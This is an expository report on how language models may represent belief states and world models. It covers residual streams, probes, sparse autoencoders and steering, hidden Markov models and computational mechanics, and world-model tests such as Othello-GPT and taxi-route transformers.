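# Belief states and world models: what a sequence model represents, and how factored and non-ergodic belief states help interpret language models

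## Background: next-token prediction and how a model's activations are read

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. Developers train these networks chiefly by having them predict text, and don't give them a grammar, a list of facts or a profile of the person whose words they continue. If a network has anything like these, it learned them in training and stores them as numbers that nobody set by hand.

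Researchers disagree about what a model's activations represent as it processes a text. One view is that they hold surface statistics, a great many regularities about which words tend to follow which. Another is that the network has a world model, an internal representation of the process that generates the text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the network also keeps a belief state, an estimate of that process's current state that is updated with each new word. Paul Riechers, a co-author of that paper, told Filan in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* that it is unclear what people mean by "world model" or by "stochastic parrot", the nickname for a model that has only surface statistics. Resolving the disagreement depends on how the network computes internally and what researchers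 can measure there.

### Tokens and the training loss

A model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Modern language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. The tokens up to a given point are the context, and the model outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for the next token. In an illustration from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

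Training compares each predicted distribution with the token that really came next. The penalty at one position is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log P(next token | context)

In the example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if "all" came next, and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if "that" did. Training adds up these losses over an enormous number of positions and makes small changes to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the total. Heintz (2026) explains in a lecture that, because logarithms turn products into sums, the weights with the lowest total loss are the ones that make the training text as a whole most probable.

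The lowest average loss that any model can achieve is usually above zero. If the four words follow "So long and thanks for" in the proportions above, no prediction can bring the average loss below 1.21, the entropy of that distribution, and only the true proportions reach it. An even split over the four words gives an average loss of 1.39. The gap between a model's loss and the minimum therefore shows how good the model is. Researchers can calculate the minimum for artificial data if they wrote the generating process, but nobody knows it for English. The formula for the loss doesn't include what a text is about or who wrote it, so the loss alone doesn't determine what internal machinery a network will develop.

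### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models. An earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), describes it as columns of stacked blocks, with one column per token in the context and 12 to 96 or more blocks per column. An embedding matrix at the bottom of each column turns the token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. An unembedding matrix at the top turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

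Each block between these ends has two parts. One of them, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. It assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and then takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions. The weights depend on the content. The network derives a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from each position being weighted, and the better the query matches a key, the larger the weight. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where "it" could be the chicken, if the sentence continues "was too tired", or the road, if it continues "was too wide". Attention at "it" draws heavily on both "chicken" and "road", and the resulting vector may carry aspects of both.

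The second part, the feed-forward layer, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, passes each entry through a simple non-linear function (in the original transformer, one that sets negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Within a block, it applies the same weights at every position.

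Both parts add their output to the vector they started from, and do not replace it. With h_ℓ for the vector at some position after block ℓ,

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of attention in block ℓ) + (output of the MLP in block ℓ)

so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that the blocks so far have written. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation comes before each part; analysts mostly leave it out of the equations.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. In small models the stream may have hundreds of dimensions, and in large ones tens of thousands. Information written into one part of that space stays there until some later layer removes it.

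If we rotated the whole space of the residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. No single coordinate is therefore special, so researchers look for directions and for shapes that span several directions. Attention in each block reads the vectors that the previous block left at the current and earlier positions, so information moves between positions only as it passes up through the layers. A transformer therefore lacks the single state that older recurrent networks pass from each token to the next.

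### Reading the activations

A model's activations are the vectors it computes while processing a text. To study them, researchers typically run the model on thousands of contexts and save the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. Each saved vector is a point in a space with too many dimensions to draw.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest way to view such a cloud. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction, perpendicular to those already found, that accounts for the most remaining variation. It also gives each direction's share of the total variance. If the points all lie on a flat sheet inside a 64-dimensional space, two directions account for all the variance, so PCA gives a rough count of the dimensions a model is using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces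 the method's use here back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 used it to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network through a sentence. The survey also warns that the directions with the most variance may not carry the information of interest, and that PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular when the underlying quantities may well overlap.

PCA needs no labels. A linear probe does. The researcher picks a quantity y whose true value is known for every context (the part of speech of the last word, say, or the probability that an ideal observer would give to each of three possibilities) and fits a matrix W and a vector b so that

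ŷ = W h + b

comes as close as possible to y. For categories the probe adds a softmax. The name comes from Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who in 2017 trained linear classifiers on the layers of a network to find out how easily each layer gave up task-relevant information, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The restriction to linear maps is deliberate. Such a map can rotate, stretch or flatten the cloud of points but cannot bend it, which leaves the probe little room to do the model's work for it.

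For numerical targets the usual score is R². It compares the probe's squared errors with those of a lazy rival that always answers with the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

If the true values in three contexts are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the probe predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, its squared errors sum to 0.02. Predicting the average, 0.5, every time would give a sum of 0.18, so R² is 1 − 0.02/0.18, or about 0.89. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average.

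A probe's high score on the data used to fit it means little. A probe on a 64-dimensional stream has 65 adjustable numbers for each output, which is generally enough to match any labels on 65 contexts. For Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model with 4,096 dimensions, the same holds for about four thousand contexts. Scoring the probe on held-out contexts, which were not used to fit it, avoids this problem. Shai and colleagues, for instance, fitted a probe on 20% of their contexts and tested it on the other 80%. Barez and colleagues also recommend refitting the probe with random labels as a control. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels reflects the probe's flexibility more than it reflects anything about the model.

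Probes can find only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this, and by mid-2024 researchers had trained them on models with billions of parameters. An SAE is a small separate network that learns a list of directions, usually several times as many as the stream has dimensions, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. The approximation is h ≈ D z, where h is the activation, the columns of D are the directions, and z holds the amount of each, almost all of them zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, trains the SAE to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the amounts. The penalty pushes most of the amounts to zero. The researcher then looks at the texts on which each direction is active and tries to name what they have in common.

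The method assumes that activations are sums of a few separate ingredients, and its results are not very stable. Barez and colleagues report that when the same SAE is trained on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the directions recur. Directions also split into narrower ones as the list grows. For example, a direction that is active for every sense of "bank" may be replaced by separate directions for investment banks and river banks. It seems safest to treat an SAE direction as a hypothesis about the model that needs checking by other means.

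### Presence and use

A linear probe that scores well on held-out contexts and badly on random labels shows that the information is present in the activations in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it to choose its next token. What one layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless another layer deletes it, so a probe may pick up information that no later layer reads. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the target, as word frequency does with part of speech. The stream also holds much more than the next prediction seems to require. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists syntactic parse trees and factual associations among the things that researchers have recovered from it.

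A low score also doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that no linear map can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a non-linear probe that recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. But more flexible probes again raise the concern that the probe, rather than the network, does the computation. Barez and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even an untrained, randomly initialised network appear to carry out an algorithm of the researcher's choosing.

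To find out whether a model uses what a probe has found, one has to change the activations and watch the output. The commonest way is steering. During a run the researcher adds a vector to the residual stream,

h̃ = h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets how far to push, and the remaining layers carry on from the altered state. The weights stay as they were. For v one can take the probe's own weights, or the average activation over one group of texts minus the average over another. Refusal is a well-known case. Subtract the average activation on prompts that a model answers from the average on prompts that it refuses, and the resulting direction can make the model refuse more or less often. A related test, amnesic probing, deletes the part of h that lies along the probe's direction and checks whether performance drops. Activation patching copies that part over from a run on a different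 text, to see whether the output moves towards what the other text would have produced.

If the output shifts as predicted, that is fair evidence that the direction has a causal effect. It is not a full explanation, because a push may disturb several things at once or work through a route the model does not normally use. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a vector's effect depends on the state it is applied to and on the computation that follows.

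Negative results are even harder to interpret. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied the errors language models make on medical questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, directions computed from differences between average activations distinguished three types of failure with 51.5% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for a random control. Probes reached 51.2% with quite different directions. But pushing the model's activations along fixed directions did not correct the errors. The model may not use that information. It may also use it, but the push may have been along the wrong one of the many directions from which the information can be read, or a single fixed push may be too crude for a quantity that should change with every context.

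## Hidden Markov models and the belief state an ideal predictor keeps

The target for a linear probe of belief states comes from a theory sixty years older than the transformer. In 1957 the statistician David Blackwell published an answer to the question of how random a sequence is, per symbol, when part of its source is hidden. *Entropy of Hidden Markov Processes and Connections to Dynamical Systems* (Marcus, Petersen and Weissman, 2011) describes his answer as the average of a very simple quantity over a typically very complicated distribution. That distribution is spread over a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a fixed list of states. Each point on the simplex is a possible belief of an observer who knows how the source works but cannot see what state it is in, and who updates that belief with each new symbol.

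### Operators and the update rule

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process that moves among latent states at random and emits a token at each move. The observer sees the tokens and never the states. Each token x has a transition operator T^(x), a matrix with one row and one column per latent state:

T^(x)_ij = P(emit x and move to state j | now in state i)

The entries in row i sum to 1 over all columns and tokens, because a process in state i must emit some token and move to some state, possibly i again. The sum of all the operators, T, gives the probabilities of moving between states, ignoring the tokens. If the process has been running for a long time and the observer has read nothing yet, the best starting belief is the stationary distribution π, which satisfies π = πT.

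Write the belief as a row vector η, whose entry η_i is the probability that the process is in state i given the context so far. Now token x arrives. Before it arrived, the probability that the process would emit x and land in state j was the sum over i of η_i T^(x)_ij, which is entry j of the vector ηT^(x). These entries usually add up to less than 1, since other tokens could have come instead. Their sum is ηT^(x)1, where 1 is a column of ones, and it is the total probability of x. By Bayes' rule the new belief is the joint probability divided by the total:

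η' = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1)

The denominator makes the entries sum to 1. It is also the probability that the observer gave to x before seeing it, so −log(ηT^(x)1) is the observer's cross-entropy loss on that token. No model can have a lower average loss than an observer who knows the operators and follows this rule. For a longer context, the observer can multiply the operators in reading order and divide once at the end. For example, the probability of the context "11" is πT^(1)T^(1)1.

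Unlike this observer, a neural network doesn't know the operators from the start. Shai and colleagues separate the two inferences it has to make. It must first learn the structure of the process, and then work out from each new context which state the process is in.

Decision theory uses the same construction. In a partially observed Markov decision problem, an agent cannot see the state of its surroundings, so it keeps a distribution over the possible states, also called a belief state, and updates it after every action and observation.

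### The Zero-One-Random process by hand

Shai and colleagues illustrate the update with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three latent states. From S_0 it emits 0 and moves to S_1. From S_1 it emits 1 and moves to S_R. From S_R it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S_0. With the states in the order S_0, S_1, S_R, and semicolons between rows, the operators are

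T^(0) = [0 1 0; 0 0 0; ½ 0 0]

T^(1) = [0 0 0; 0 0 1; ½ 0 0]

The process spends a third of its time in each state, so the observer starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is 1, it cannot have come from S_0. The process starts in S_1 and emits a 1 with probability 1/3, which leaves it in S_R. It starts in S_R and emits a 1 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which leaves it in S_0. So ηT^(1) = (1/6, 0, 1/3). The entries sum to 1/2, the probability that the first token is 1, and dividing by this sum gives the belief (1/3, 0, 2/3).

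Suppose the second token is also 1. S_0 cannot emit a 1, so its probability contributes nothing to the new belief. S_R, which has probability 2/3, emits a 1 half the time and moves to S_0, so ηT^(1) = (1/3, 0, 0). Dividing by the total, 1/3, gives (1, 0, 0). The observer is now certain that the process is in S_0 and that the next token is 0. The observer always knows the state from then on, because each state has only one successor.

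Other contexts lead elsewhere, but not to many places. Starting from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and following every possible token, the observer can reach only seven beliefs, counting the first:

| Shortest context | Belief (S_0, S_1, S_R) | P(next token is 1) | P(token after next is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
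| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 00 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

After two tokens, the observer is certain of the state unless those tokens were 10, and after three it is always certain. The expected loss falls as the observer becomes more certain. Measured in bits, with a fair coin toss having an expected loss of 1, it is 1 on the first token, 0.92 on the second, 0.67 on the third and 0.33 from the fourth onwards. The lowest possible long-run average for this process is 0.33 bits per token, because one token in three is random.

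### Contexts that imply the same future

In three rows of the table, for the empty context, 10 and 01, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but for different reasons. After 01, the observer knows that a random bit is due. After 10, the observer doesn't know whether the process is in S_0, which would emit a 0, or in S_1, which would emit a 1. The three contexts give different probabilities for the token after next. After 01 it is certainly 0, since S_0 follows the random bit. It is 1 with probability 3/4 after 10 and with probability 1/2 after the empty context.

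It would be wrong, then, to treat these contexts as interchangeable because they agree about the next token. The standard criterion is stricter. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, put two contexts w and w' in the same predictive state if

P(next k tokens | w) = P(next k tokens | w') for every k ≥ 1

that is, if they imply the same distribution over all futures. The contexts 11 and 011 count as the same state under this definition, although they have different lengths and different beginnings. Both leave the process in S_0.

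Researchers have reinvented this idea many times under different names, starting with the philosopher Wesley Salmon in 1971 and the probabilist Frank Knight in 1975, according to *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026). In physics, Crutchfield and Young (1989) grouped histories by the futures they imply and called the groups causal states. Their paper led to the field of computational mechanics, which *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces back to methods for identifying chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids. The causal states of a process, together with the probabilities of moving between them, make up its ε-machine. *Theory and Algorithms for Hidden Markov Models and Generalized Hidden Markov Models* (Upper, 1997) extended the definition to HMMs and also studied a wider class of models whose operators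 may have negative entries.

The main theorems are in *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001). Causal states predict the future as well as the complete history does. Apart from cases of probability zero, any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well subdivides the causal states, so it needs at least as much memory. If it needs exactly as much, it is the same grouping under different labels. Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" only in the very weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi prefer "predictive state" to avoid implying anything stronger.

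*Computational Mechanics* also describes the grouping as a series of refinements. The first step groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next token. The second step splits any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two tokens, the third does the same for the next three, and so on. In the Zero-One-Random process, the first step makes five groups, because three of the seven beliefs give even odds for the next token. The second step separates those three, and no later step splits any group.

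### Why the next-token distribution is too little to remember

Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that someone who only wants to predict the next few tokens could stop refining early and use fewer states. A language model is trained to predict only the next token, so why would it need more than the five groups?

Suppose a predictor cannot look back at the text, so it computes each new memory from only its current memory and the token that has just arrived. Suppose also that it gives the correct next-token probabilities at every step. Then two contexts with different futures must leave it with different memories, even if they agree about the next token. If two contexts w and w' left it with the same memory, its memories would still match after any continuation added to both, and so would its next-token predictions. The probability of a whole future is the product of these one-step predictions,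 so w and w' would give every future the same probability, which makes them the same predictive state.

A predictor that kept only the next-token distribution could not distinguish 10 from 01. If a 0 comes next, then after 10 the process must have been in S_0 and a 1 must follow, whereas after 01 the new 0 was the random bit and another 0 must follow. Because the two cases are equally common, this predictor can do no better than even odds, and it loses a full bit on a token that the ideal observer would have predicted with certainty.

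Shalizi and Shalizi (2004), in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, turned the argument into an algorithm for finding the states from data. It starts with a single state and adds more whenever a statistical test detects that histories within a state have different next-token distributions. It then splits states until the current state and the next token always determine the next state. The algorithm tests only next-token predictions, but this second stage lets it recover the states that matter for the whole future, given enough data and a process with finitely many causal states that a short enough context can identify. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi have since extended the underlying theorem from discrete symbols to continuous measurements.

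The theorem assumes a predictor that carries all its information about the past forward in one state, as a recurrent network does. A transformer can attend to earlier positions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

### The mixed-state presentation

The seven beliefs can serve as the states of a new HMM. From belief η, it emits token x with probability ηT^(x)1 and moves to the updated belief. In computational mechanics, this new HMM is called the mixed-state presentation, where "mixed state" means a belief. It describes how an observer's belief changes as the tokens generated by the original HMM arrive.

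Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, explain how to find the observer's possible beliefs and the transitions between them. The procedure starts from π and calculates the probability of each possible next token and the belief that token leads to. It then does the same for each new belief until no more appear. For the Zero-One-Random process, this gives seven beliefs. In three of them the observer knows the hidden state, and once it reaches one of these it cycles through the three forever. The other four occur only near the start, before the observer knows the state.

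The beliefs depend on which HMM the observer assumes, and many HMMs can produce the same tokens. For example, a fair coin can be described by an HMM with two states, where heads always leads to the first state and tails to the second, but both states give heads half the time. The observer's belief is (1, 0) after heads and (0, 1) after tails, but the predictions for future tosses are the same. Counting the starting belief, there are three beliefs but only one predictive state. Riechers and colleagues note that building the mixed-state presentation of the mixed-state presentation removes such redundancies. This matters for interpreting networks because they receive only tokens, and keeping distinctions that never show up in the tokens would not improve their predictions. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi make the related point that data alone generally cannot identify a model's latent states but can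 identify predictive states, because these are defined by what will be observed.

An observer can need only a few beliefs and still have to look arbitrarily far back. The Even process, a standard example with two latent states, emits 1s only in even-sized blocks between 0s. After a long run of 1s, what can come next depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, so no fixed number of recent tokens is enough. Yet the observer needs only four beliefs. Until the first 0 appears, each 1 switches the belief between its starting value, (2/3, 1/3), and (1/2, 1/2). From the first 0 onward, the observer is always certain which of the two states the process is in, which gives the other two beliefs.

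### Predicting can take more states than generating

In both of these processes the observer ends up certain of the hidden state, because the current state and the next token together determine the next state. HMMs with this property are called unifilar. In other HMMs, an observer who knows the current state can become unsure of the state after seeing the next token, and the number of possible beliefs may be infinite.

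Jurgens and Crutchfield's simplest example has two states and two tokens, here called a and b. From state 1 the process always emits a, and then stays or moves to state 2 with equal probability. From state 2 it either emits a and stays, or emits b and returns to state 1, again with equal probability. A b tells the observer that the process is in state 1, so the belief is (1, 0). One a later it is (1/2, 1/2), then (1/3, 2/3), then (1/4, 3/4), and after n of them

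η = (1/(n+1), n/(n+1))

The probability that the next token is b is n/(2(n+1)), which is 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and approaches 1/2 as n grows. These probabilities are all different, so no two of the beliefs can be merged. Predicting the sequence perfectly therefore takes infinitely many states, even though a machine with two states generates it.

This is also where Blackwell's problem came from. For a unifilar HMM, a formula of Claude Shannon's gives the randomness per token directly from the states. Applied to the two states of this example it gives 1 bit, which is too much, since it also counts the hidden choice between staying and moving that the tokens don't reveal. Blackwell's formula averages over beliefs in place of latent states:

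randomness per token = average over η of [ −Σ_x (ηT^(x)1) log₂(ηT^(x)1) ]

Each belief counts in proportion to how often the observer holds it. In the example, the result is about 0.68 bits, the lowest long-run loss any predictor could reach. When there is no simple list of beliefs to sum over, Jurgens and Crutchfield generate a long sequence, update the belief after each symbol, and average over the sequence.

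For most HMMs that are not unifilar, the set of reachable beliefs is uncountable and often a fractal. This is because each token maps the whole simplex to a region inside it. Each region holds a shrunken, distorted copy of the full set of beliefs, and that copy contains smaller copies, one for each possible previous token. At finer scales, a belief's position reflects older tokens. Mess3, a family of three-state HMMs that became the main test case for transformers, has this kind of belief geometry.

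Counting states exaggerates the difficulty, however, because the observer rarely gets far along the list. In the two-state example, beliefs that follow ten or more a's in a row occur only about 0.6% of the time. Computational mechanics therefore also measures memory by the entropy of the states, which weights each state by how often it occurs. The two latent states have an entropy of 1 bit, and the infinite list of beliefs has an entropy of about 2.7 bits. Riechers and Crutchfield (2017), in *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I*, define a process's generative complexity as the least information that any generator of it must store. They add that the generator with the lowest entropy need not be the one with the fewest states. For fractal sets of beliefs, the entropy grows without limit as one tracks the belief more finely.

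If small errors are acceptable, a predictor needs much less memory. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, consider an alarm that sounds with probability 1/10 in a quiet regime and 9/10 in a noisy one. The regime is hidden and switches with probability 1/5 at each step. Starting from even odds, one alarm raises the belief that the next step will be in the noisy regime to 0.74, and a second raises it to about 0.78. The belief can never pass 0.8, because even an observer certain that the current regime is noisy must allow for a 1/5 chance of a switch. Feng and Meng let the observer round the belief to a fixed grid after every update. In this example, each update shrinks the gap between two beliefs, measured by the ratios of their entries, to at most 60% of its previous size, so the total error never exceeds 2.5 times the error from a single rounding. With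 29 states, which fit in five bits, the observer can give the probability of any future event to within about 10% of its true value, however far ahead the event is. Feng and Meng prove that a similar bound holds for every HMM in which all moves between states are possible.

A predictor that rounds its belief needs more states to generate text than to answer questions about it. If it samples a token, uses it to update the rounded belief, and repeats, as a recurrent language model does, the small errors in its successive predictions add up. To keep the probability of every possible continuation within the same 10%, Feng and Meng's construction uses 257 states for 100 tokens and 3,139 for 10,000, though the minimums they can prove are only 6 and 11. The machine doesn't need these extra states if it may store a hidden random choice. It can then draw one regime at random from its belief and run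 the original two-state process from there, without using the belief again. This takes 31 states in total for text of any length.

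## World models: what was claimed, how it was tested, and how a belief state differs

From about 2021, researchers argued over whether training on text alone could give a language model anything equivalent to the ideal observer's operators. The sceptics' slogan, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, 2021). *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) summarises the sceptics' view that good performance may come from memorising a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the text. A model that relies on such a list may fail on text unlike its training data.

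Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, took the opposite view in a March 2023 interview. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance, and Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led ...". Shai and colleagues call this kind of intuition natural but not formal. Neither side had a measurement that could settle the matter for English, because nobody can write down the true state behind a text the way they can write down the state of a board game.

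### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it the board, the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

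The top prediction of the model trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the model trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then fitted probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% for a randomly initialised network. A probe with one hidden layer had an error of only 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on the random network stayed near 26%. To test whether the network uses this information, they changed its activations until the probe's output changed colour for one disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves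 on the altered board. On average, 0.12 predictions per position were wrong, against 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 against 2.59).

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents the board linearly when each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was non-linear because they labelled discs as black or white. With the new labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. Black's discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a direction that means "mine" cannot mean "black" throughout the game. The new labels also made steering simple. Adding the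 probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream changed the predicted moves as accurately as the earlier method, with 0.10 errors per position.

The board only partly explains how the network chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often has the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changes its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both the board and a cruder rule. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without labelled examples, and similar board features across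 the models.

### Operators in the weights, beliefs in the activations

These papers call the representation of the board a world model, but in this report the world model is the set of operators T^(x). For Othello, these are the rules about legal moves and flipped discs. A network learns them in training, stores them in its weights and applies the same ones to every game. It needn't store them as matrices, as long as something in the weights has the same effect. The belief state η is the current estimate of which state the process is in. It is represented in the activations and changes with every token.

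This distinction is hard to see in Othello because the belief is so simple. The starting position is known, and each move leads from one board to exactly one other, so every row of T^(x) has at most one non-zero entry. If η has a 1 for the current board and 0 everywhere else, ηT^(x) also has a single non-zero entry, and dividing by the total turns that entry into 1. The belief therefore always moves from one corner of the simplex to another. Shai and colleagues accordingly identify board states with belief states in games where nothing is hidden. They add that the simplex for any realistic game has more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer would have to store the belief in compressed form.

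Suppose the first move of a transcript is illegible. Four boards are then possible, one for each opening (C5, D6, E3 and F4), and if the players move at random, the belief is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). White replies C4, which is legal after C5 and D6 but not after E3 or F4, so the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). The rules are the same as before, but the state is now uncertain, as it nearly always is for a reader of ordinary text.

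Using a probe to read the board from Othello-GPT's internal representation tests the model's belief, and editing that representation and checking the model's moves also tests something about its operators. The model mostly picked moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could reach that board, so its weights must contain something like a general rule for legal moves. A memorised list of correlations between moves would not easily explain this result.

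### Merging and separating contexts

A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. With 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal prediction in more than 99% of states, though it keeps no record of the board. A model whose next-token predictions are nearly perfect may therefore be far from recovering the rules, even though perfect predictions would imply that it had recovered them completely.

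Their alternative applies to processes that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. "Deterministic" here means unifilar, and the tokens themselves can still be random. For a context w, let

L(w) = {futures u : P(u | w) > 0}

be the set of continuations that are possible after it. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result from the 1950s, two contexts lead to the same state of the smallest such automaton exactly when L(w) = L(w'). This is predictive equivalence with each probability reduced to "possible" or "impossible". It is a coarser criterion, since two coins with different biases allow all the same sequences, but it has the same form and also covers whole futures.

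The criterion gives two tests. In the compression test, Vafa and colleagues take two contexts that lead to the same state and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, they take contexts that lead to different states and check whether the model finds the continuations that are possible after only one of them. A trained model gives every token some probability, so they count a token as allowed if its probability exceeds 0.01.

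"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, represented as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The three sets of training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths on a map with randomly altered distances, and random walks.

| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Linear probe finds the intersection | Same-state contexts merged | Real differences found |
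|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Altered distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three models score very well on the older measures, although the legal-turn figures are rounded. The shortest-path model finds the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of addresses. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three-quarters of its turns replaced. But a map reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets, some of which would have to pass over others. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's, was much closer to the real one.

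Part of the shortfall may come from the data, because the tests compare the model with the street map, not with the best possible predictor of the routes. A legal turn away from the shortest path never occurs in the shortest-path data, so an ideal predictor of those data would give it no probability and would score lower on the distinction test. With altered distances, the route so far gives clues about the alterations, so an ideal predictor would have reason to treat two arrivals at the same corner differently. This explanation applies less to random walks, where the model still failed to merge half of the pairs.

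The same pattern appears in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games does well on both tests and the version trained on championship games does badly on both, although their scores on the older measures are nearly the same. Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models of the time puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but treated equivalent sets of clues as equivalent only 21% of the time. The best model did so 53% of the time.

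### What carries over to a new task

A network might contain the right state and still not rely on it when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning models (training them further) on many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state, then checking how each model generalised to other inputs. A model that relies on the true state should give matching answers for inputs in the same state, and often different answers for inputs in different states.

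The main example from Vafa and colleagues is a transformer with 109 million parameters that predicts the positions of planets in simulated solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine the next position, so they form the true state. After fine-tuning on functions of that state, the model gave similar outputs for very different orbits and different outputs for very similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², but the search found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true state.

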